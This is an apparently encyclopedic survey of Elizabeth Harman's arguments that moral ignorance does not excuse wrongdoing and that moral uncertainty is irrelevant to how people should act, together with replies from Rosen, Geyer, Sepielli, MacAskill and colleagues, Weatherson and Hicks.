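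In *Does moral ignorance excuse?*, Levy raises a related worry about people in the past who did terrible things that their societies accepted. If they weren't fully ignorant, we need to explain how they could have acted so badly, and Levy argues that the plausible explanations imply either that they aren't blameworthy or that we have no standing to blame them. Harman doesn't need to deny that the slaveholder was ignorant, so she doesn't have to explain how he could have acted so badly without being fully ignorant. Her account is about who deserves blame, so she could also accept that we have no standing to blame him.

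### Can someone be justified in a terrible belief?

Moral testimony raises a harder problem. A professor can learn from a wise colleague's word alone that it would be wrong to fail a struggling student. If testimony can give people moral knowledge, it seems that it should sometimes also give them justified moral beliefs that are false. Someone who acted on such a belief would be acting reasonably, and it is hard to see how we could blame them.

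Harman suggests, in what she calls a speculative proposal, that testimony can give us moral knowledge but can never justify a false moral belief. Whether a belief is justified depends on all of a person's evidence, and ordinary life gives everyone plenty of evidence for the moral truth. A Mafia killer knows from his own experience that pain is bad and that people have plans they want to live to carry out. He may not see what follows from this, since it isn't easy to see, but this evidence still outweighs what his elders told him.

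Everyone plausibly has strong evidence against murder, but it is much less plausible that everyone has enough evidence to settle every moral question, including those that still divide thoughtful people. Harman also considers children raised in racist or sexist communities, whose upbringing may have trained their feelings to support the wrong view. She answers that such communities always teach factual falsehoods too, for example that one race is less intelligent, and that her proposal covers only purely moral claims. This answer protects the proposal, but if real bigotry usually involves mistakes of fact, people like Max, who are wrong only about morality, may be rarer than her examples suggest. We would then also have to ask whether the real bigots' factual mistakes were innocent, and Harman notes that they often aren't.

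Harman's main view could still hold without the proposal that no false moral belief is ever justified. In the testimony paper she grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody is to blame for acting on a justified belief, but she questions this elsewhere. We may owe our friends the benefit of the doubt, for instance, even when the evidence justifies thinking badly of them. If so, a belief can be justified and still wrong somebody. She would then blame the Mafia killer even if his belief were justified. This position is harsher than the proposal but easier to defend.

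Another, moderate position is that false moral beliefs excuse people only when those beliefs are justified. Harman points out that this doesn't match how we treat mistakes of fact. If someone makes an honest slip in reasoning and hurts a person they meant to help, we often excuse them even though their belief wasn't justified.

A different moderate view concerns people whose ignorance is their own fault. James Goodrich's "In Defense of Moderation", in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023), describes a lifeguard who slips out of a training session to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. Later she fails to save a drowning infant because she never learned the right kind of CPR. Holly Smith argued that she is to blame for slipping out but not for failing to save the infant, because by then she has only good motives. Goodrich thinks she can be partly to blame for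 that failure too. In his view, doing wrong can itself make a person culpable, even without a bad motive, and motives matter because they determine whether the person has an excuse. This challenges accounts like Harman's, which explain blame by the lack of care behind an act. But Goodrich considers only ignorance of ordinary facts, so his argument gives Max no partial excuse.

### Emily, Sam and Harry

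In *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (2017), Harman raises a problem for her own view. Emily is an engineer trying to rescue ten people from a collapsed building. She knows the relevant physics and where every wall and person is. These facts imply that removing part of one wall would save all ten, but the reasoning is tricky and the oxygen is running out. Without realizing this, she goes ahead with another plan, which saves nine. Emily has let someone die unnecessarily, but she clearly isn't to blame.

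Harman wants to say that Sam, a slaveholder, is to blame because he knows that his act has a feature that makes it wrong. But Emily also knows that her act has such a feature. She could give a long description of the walls, the people and the physics, and any act that fits it lets someone die unnecessarily. We might reply that the long description isn't really what makes her act wrong, but Harry's case blocks this reply. He keeps making advances to a subordinate who keeps rejecting them, but doesn't realize that this is sexual harassment. He is still to blame, so knowing the facts that *make* it harassment must be enough.

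Missing a further fact about what will happen doesn't always excuse people, so it isn't enough to say that Emily misses such a fact while Harry misses only what his behavior amounts to. In 2011 Harman said that someone who smells gas in a blackout and lights a match may be to blame for not realizing that it could cause an explosion. Perhaps Emily is excused because her reasoning was so much harder, but then Rosen's defenders will ask why difficulty doesn't excuse Sam. A better answer is that Emily cares about the tenth person and Harry doesn't care enough about his subordinate. This is surely true, but Harman would still have to explain why Emily's willingness to do something that fits the long description doesn't count as a failure to care. Harman leaves the puzzle open but keeps her judgments about the three cases. Abbate (2020) replies in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact* that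 the puzzle has a solution.

### Do ordinary people excuse moral ignorance?

Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, found experimentally that whether a person knows the facts affects how much others blame them. The results for moral ignorance are less clear. Theisen and Andow (2026), in *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance*, ran two preregistered experiments with 500 participants in total. They asked participants how far people were to blame for everyday moral transgressions and for not knowing that these were wrong. They tested whether blame depended on the wrongdoers having met their procedural obligations, on bias in their moral evidence, and on the difficulty of the moral question.

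Biased evidence slightly reduced blame for both the act and the ignorance. Meeting procedural obligations, which are central to Rosen's view, had no consistent effect, alone or combined with biased evidence. Participants gave less blame when the moral question was difficult, but this had nothing to do with ignorance being an excuse. The two kinds of blame were strongly correlated. That fits Harman's view that the act and the belief are blameworthy together, but it fits Rosen's equally well, since he thinks blame for the act depends on blame for the ignorance.

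Theisen and Andow got a different result in an exploratory analysis of only those participants who had passed the checks on whether they thought the wrongdoer had met their obligations and had biased evidence. Among them, moral ignorance had a moderate to large excusing effect. But only a third of participants passed both checks for this combination, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, had summarized an earlier version of the study more bluntly, saying that lay people did not see moral ignorance as an excuse. In the published paper, Theisen and Andow conclude that such an excuse is possible in principle, but that many people are reluctant to accept that conscientious people may be unable to reach the moral truth.

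The experiments bear on how much weight to give our reactions to Max, though they concerned everyday transgressions rather than murder, and no survey can show whether he deserves blame, since most people could be wrong about that. Harman asks us to suppose that Max has thought responsibly about morality. If readers don't believe this, as many participants seem not to have believed similar descriptions of people who committed much milder wrongs, then they are blaming a careless Max, whom Rosen could blame too. Harman needs the judgment of people who accept her description, and the small group of participants who accepted such descriptions were the most willing to excuse the wrongdoer.

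## Should a person who is unsure what is right take the morally cautious option?

Unlike Max, who has no doubts about killing for the Mafia, many people are unsure what is right when they face a moral choice. In "The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty", Harman describes B, who is 90 percent sure of having a minor duty to do something but has a 10 percent credence that doing it would be gravely wrong.

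It is natural to think that B should hold back. People buy fire insurance without expecting their houses to burn down, because even a small chance of disaster makes it worth the price. If B goes ahead and the act turns out to be gravely wrong, "I believed I had to" is a poor answer to the victim, because B knew about the risk and took it for the sake of a minor duty. This reasoning reflects what Harman calls Uncertaintism, the view that a person's credences in moral claims help determine how that person should act.

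The best-known version is a rule to maximize expected moral value. For each option, B weights how wrong it would be on each moral view by B's credence in that view. Suppose that the minor wrong counts 1 and the grave wrong counts 100. Refraining then has an expected wrongness of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and acting has an expected wrongness of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so B should refrain. With these credences, the rule favors refraining whenever the grave wrong is more than nine times as bad as the minor one.

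The figures 1 and 100 assume that we can compare the size of wrongs across moral theories. Someone might be torn between utilitarianism, which requires pushing one person in front of a train to save five, and Kantianism, which forbids it. To apply the rule, they would need to know whether letting five people die is as bad according to utilitarianism as killing one is according to Kantianism. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the rule for cases where such comparisons are possible, but point out that they often may not be. A theory can rank acts, and even fix how large one moral gap is relative to another, without fixing a unit that it shares with other theories. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by the same positive amount leaves the theory unchanged, but it can change what the rule recommends. If we rescale B's grave wrong from 100 to 5 and leave the minor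 wrong at 1, the expected wrongness of acting is only 0.5, and B should go ahead. Harman doesn't try to solve this problem. She thinks nothing practical depends on it, because Uncertaintism is false.

### The argument from blame

Philosophers distinguish an objective "should", which depends on the facts, from a subjective "should", which depends on the person's beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Frank Jackson. Susan, a doctor, thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. Drug A cures condition A but kills anyone with condition C, drug C does the reverse, and drug B almost completely cures either condition. The patient in fact has condition C, so Susan objectively should use drug C, but given her beliefs, she subjectively should use drug B.

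Uncertaintism concerns the subjective kind, and it counts Susan's beliefs about morality as well as those about medicine. Harman also takes it to be a moral claim. It isn't advice on how B can best get what B wants, since the case for caution seems just as good if B doesn't care about morality at all. Her main argument has two premises:

1. If Uncertaintism is true, false moral views exculpate.
2. False moral views don't exculpate.

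It follows that Uncertaintism is false. Harman defends the second premise with the cases of Max and Gail, so readers who thought Max might be blameless have no reason to accept this argument.

Harman supports the first premise with the extreme case of certainty. If credences determine how people should act, then someone who is sure of a false moral view should do what it requires. Harman adds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they subjectively should not have done it, which is why Anne isn't to blame for the poisoning. Max is sure he must kill, so according to Uncertaintism he does what he subjectively should and is therefore blameless.

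An Uncertaintist might reply that the theory applies only to people who are in doubt, but Geyer (2018) shows in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability* that this restriction doesn't help. Suppose a killer is unsure which of several moral theories is true, but every one of them ranks the killing above the alternatives. She is morally uncertain, yet any way of weighing the theories will favor the killing.

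### What Actualism implies

Harman's own view is Actualism. She holds that how a person subjectively should act usually depends on that person's beliefs and credences about the non-moral facts and on the morality that is actually true. A person's moral beliefs and credences matter only when they give her grounds for beliefs about her non-moral situation.

Barbara and Bob both seem to be in B's position. Barbara is a police officer and a poor shot who has promised her superior that she will practice today. At the range, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. If so, and she shoots, she would very likely hit the cleaner. Barbara should obviously not shoot. According to Harman, the reason is that she might kill someone, and we don't need to add that she might be doing something she regards as wrong.

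Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he already taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a conservative speaker who says it is a grave wrong to teach a woman to drive. The speaker disputes none of Bob's factual beliefs, and Bob still knows that women drive as well as men. But he now thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the speaker's moral view is right. If teaching her would be wrong enough according to that view, Uncertaintism implies that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that if he refuses, she can reasonably resent him even if she knows he was only being morally careful.

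The difference that matters to an Actualist is that Barbara doesn't know what her bullet will hit, while Bob knows exactly what he would be doing to his daughter.

Harman thinks much of the appeal of Uncertaintism comes from another kind of case. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 percent sure that he must beat slaves who disobey, but abolitionist speeches have given him a 10 percent credence that this is deeply wrong. Both views imply that he shouldn't beat them. Actualism explains this better, as we can see by varying his doubt. With the figures used for B, Uncertaintism implies that he should refrain only while his doubt is above 1 in 101. If he stops going to the speeches and his doubt falls to half a percent, it implies that he should resume the beatings. On Harman's view, he should refrain however confident he becomes, because he knows that he is beating captive people.

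The exception for moral beliefs as evidence applies when, for example, a woman can press a button but doesn't know what it does. She and her adviser both have sound moral views, and the adviser tells her only that pressing it has a 90 percent chance of being a minor duty and a 10 percent chance of being gravely wrong. She should not press it, because the adviser's statement gives her reason to think that doing so might kill or seriously injure someone.

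The exception also has a strange result, which Harman accepts in a footnote. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to press a green button. Arthur has many bad moral views, so he infers that the button does one of the terrible things he thinks are required. In fact it does something good. Actualism implies that he shouldn't press it, although the oracle has told him, correctly, that he must. Harman replies that Arthur is to blame for his moral beliefs, which may make it less odd to blame him for pressing the button too. The result counts against Actualism, but only slightly, because people rarely learn that an act is required from a perfect source that won't say what the act is.

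### Mary's reasoning

Uncertaintists may say that they don't really disagree with Harman. They can agree that Bob should teach his daughter, given the true morality and his factual beliefs, and add that what he should do given everything he believes is a further question. Harman answers that Actualism is about this further question, and that taking all of Bob's beliefs into account doesn't mean that all of them must affect the answer.

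Harman gives the example of Mary, who trusts a bad way of reasoning, one that leads to conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Mary correctly sees that it would lead her to believe a certain claim. Harman says Mary still shouldn't believe the claim, because trusting bad reasoning doesn't make it good. So people's beliefs about how they should think don't determine how they should think, and Harman infers that their beliefs about how they should act needn't determine how they should act.

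This is convincing, but it doesn't fully establish Actualism. Harman considers a man who reasons well to a conclusion after someone he respects has told him that reasoning of this kind is bad. He is 90 percent sure the criticism is mistaken. She finds it plausible that he should still be slightly less confident in his conclusion, which would mean that his doubts about his reasoning do affect what he should believe. She replies that ethics may differ from the theory of belief in this respect. That is possible, but an opponent can say the same about Mary. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, points out that one could reject Uncertaintism because of Mary and still think that moral beliefs have some bearing on what people should do.

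Sepielli's own account of Mary separates two kinds of rationality. Believing the claim is irrational relative to her evidence but rational relative to her view of what that evidence supports, and there is no further fact about which is more rational overall. Sepielli can therefore call the reasoning bad and still explain, as Harman does not, why it would be odd for Mary to refuse a conclusion she thinks follows.

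### Would justified doubts be different?

Uncertaintists can narrow their view so that only a person's justified moral credences count, or only those the person would be justified in having. Harman notes that this gives up one attraction of the original view, the idea that people can't do better than to act on their own beliefs.

She then adapts her argument to the narrower view, which implies that *justified* certainty in a false moral view frees a person from blame. She denies this too, since she would blame Max even if his elders' word had justified his belief. One objection is that people can't be to blame for a belief if they had no alternative to it. She replies that people with justified beliefs sometimes did have an alternative. For example, I may reasonably take your word for something even though I could have thought it through and found that you were wrong.

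This answer is hard to reconcile with her suggestion elsewhere that a false moral belief can never be justified. If that is true, Max's certainty isn't justified, so the narrower view doesn't excuse him and her adapted argument no longer applies. The narrower view would also agree with Actualism much more often, since people's evidence would usually favor the true morality. Harman therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that false moral beliefs can be justified.

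Under that assumption, Geyer rejects her premise, as do MacAskill and colleagues. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and say that Hitler was to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain it was right. But they think that someone who has considered all the available facts and moral arguments, and still fails to find the truth, has done all we can expect. Geyer finds it much harder to blame Max and Gail once we imagine that everyone they had reason to trust approved of such killings.

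Geyer also offers the case of Glinda, who is confident that abortion is wrong and is justified in thinking so. Suppose that it isn't wrong, and that she has a strong moral reason to have one, because giving birth could well kill her and leave her other children without a mother. Geyer expects that we won't blame her, whatever she does. Harman would have to say that if Glinda wrongly refuses the abortion because of her belief, she cares too little about something that matters, presumably her children. That is hard to believe of someone who may be in agony over them. This case tests Harman's premise better than Max's does, because our horror at murder doesn't affect our judgment of Glinda.

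### Which "should" is it?

The first premise faces a different objection. Harman moves from what a person should do to whether we can blame them, and this works only if the "should" is moral. A burglar who chooses the most sensible way into a house is no less guilty for doing so. Geyer argues that theories of moral uncertainty are best read as being about what is *rational*, and that Harman's argument is sound only against a small group of theories that nobody defends.

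MacAskill and colleagues develop one version of this. They imagine a morally conscientious person, who prefers doing right to doing wrong and minds grave wrongs more than minor ones, and ask what it would be rational for her to choose given her moral credences. They also allow that the "should" might instead express a second level of moral requirement, for people who don't know what the first level requires.

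Harman anticipates the general strategy and says that it makes Uncertaintism uninteresting. In her example, Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old and that Tom says it isn't. Nora should believe Tom if we consider only what he says and ignore the scientists, but nobody needs to know that. Similarly, we could work out what Bob should do going only by his moral credences, but he has no reason to be guided by them alone.

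Geyer thinks this complaint is fair against the view Harman has in mind, but not against the rational reading. Sepielli replies that only some partial questions are worth asking. He thinks it is pointless to go only by Tom, but useful to go by the chances that various moral views are true, because that gives people who want to do right their best attempt at doing it.

I think the critics have the better argument about the word "should", but they give up a lot by making it. If Uncertaintism is only about rationality, it no longer implies that Bob morally should break his promise, and his daughter can resent him as Harman says. It also doesn't explain by itself why B's victim has a complaint, and explaining that was a large part of caution's appeal. MacAskill and colleagues try to recover some of this by saying that people who take grave moral risks fail to act as a conscientious person would,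 which is one kind of moral failing.

Sepielli's second reply to the first premise replaces a person's credences with what some philosophers call epistemic probabilities. When you decide whether to take an umbrella, your rule is "if it's raining, take one", and you don't ask whether you *believe* it's raining. Similarly, Sepielli thinks a conscientious person's rule refers to the chance that a moral view is true rather than to her credence in it. Bob has a 10 percent credence in the speaker's view, but Sepielli puts the chance that it is true at about zero, because morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not women's "proper roles". So Bob's refusal isn't right in any sense Sepielli wants to defend, and his doubts don't excuse it.

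This gives the verdict Harman wants, but only from Sepielli's point of view. Bob thinks the chance *is* 10 percent, so if he follows the rule as well as he can, he will refuse to teach his daughter. Sepielli's theory gives Harman's verdict when we use it to judge Bob, but the same verdict as ordinary Uncertaintism when Bob uses it to decide.

### Can anyone follow Actualism?

Sepielli's main objection to Actualism is that people who don't know which moral view is true can't use the advice to do whatever the true one requires, given the facts as they see them. Sepielli argues that an act can't be your best try at doing right unless you can identify it as such.

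A second case about Susan, from MacAskill and colleagues, illustrates this complaint. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a human's or to count for nothing. The whole vial would give the human a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee a welfare of 100. If they share it, each will have 49.

| Option | Value if only the human counts | Value if both count equally | Average |
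|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The two moral views are easy to compare here because they agree about what the human's welfare is worth. On either view, splitting the drug is only slightly worse than the best option, and it is hard to deny that Susan should do it. But if chimpanzees do count equally, actualism implies that Susan should give the animal everything and let the human die, for a gain of 2 points, even though she thinks it just as likely that the animal doesn't matter at all.

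This is the most difficult case for Harman. She has to say that Susan shouldn't split the drug, though not that Susan deserves serious blame for splitting it, since the principle linking blame to the subjective "should" doesn't imply that everyone who does what they shouldn't is to blame. Caution looks much better in Susan's case, where both views are reasonable, than in Bob's, which suggests that Bob's case is persuasive partly because the view that tempts him is ugly. One could therefore count a person's doubts only when they are choosing between reasonable views, but Harman would ask who decides which views are reasonable, since Bernard's neighbors would have given the wrong answer.

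Harman has a better answer to the general demand for guidance. People can also be unsure how to deal with moral uncertainty, and unsure how to deal with that further uncertainty. Sepielli thinks that approaches will often favor the same act, so a person can be sure what to do without being sure which approach is right. But MacAskill and colleagues concede that every theory must at some point apply to people who don't accept it. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty however you like" applies to people who reject it. If some rule has to bind people whatever they believe, an Actualist can ask why it shouldn't be morality itself. This shows that no theory can guide everyone, but it doesn't help Susan decide what to do about the vial.

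Brian Weatherson defended a view close to Harman's in "Running Risks Morally" (2014). He argued that good people care about things like helping others and keeping promises, and that hedging between moral theories shows a fetish for rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both those things and rightness. They argue that someone who came to see that an act was wrong, but wasn't moved by this to care about what made it wrong, would be missing something. They also note that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding, which already lets some moral doubts affect what people do. Harman objects that people like Bob give weight to things that don't matter, an argument that doesn't depend on the charge of fetishism.

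Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, rejects both sides. Hicks objects to the rule of maximizing expected value because it implies that someone torn between torturing puppies and torturing kittens should go ahead and torture one or the other. But Hicks also thinks that views like Harman's demand the impossible. In Hicks's example, Ayo, a very conscientious doctor, has enough of a drug to cure either two patients or one disabled patient who needs a larger dose, and doesn't know which would be right. Ayo could also consult the hospital's ethicist and follow the advice. Hicks argues that Ayo is so averse to moral risk that choosing either treatment directly would require a change of character that isn't itself a response to reasons. Morality can't require such a change, according to Hicks, so Ayo should go to the ethicist, even if one of the treatments is in fact better.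 In general, Hicks holds, people should take the best of the options open to them as the agents they currently are.

Hicks's view agrees with Harman about Bob, who can presumably bring himself to teach his daughter despite his doubts. It is more humane toward Ayo than Actualism is. But it makes what people should do depend on how scrupulous they are, so a more reckless doctor in Ayo's place should pick the better treatment without asking anyone. The view could also imply that a fanatic who is sincerely devoted to doing right should do something terrible, if nothing better is possible for him. Hicks thinks such people are rare, because nearly everyone cares about something good or can at least stop to examine their beliefs. Hicks admits that the view doesn't reliably guide anyone either, since people who are unsure what matters morally usually can't tell which of their options is best. Hicks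 replies, as Harman could in defense of Actualism, that a true account of what people should do is different from useful advice, just as a coach who says "keep your eye on the ball" isn't describing the perfect swing.
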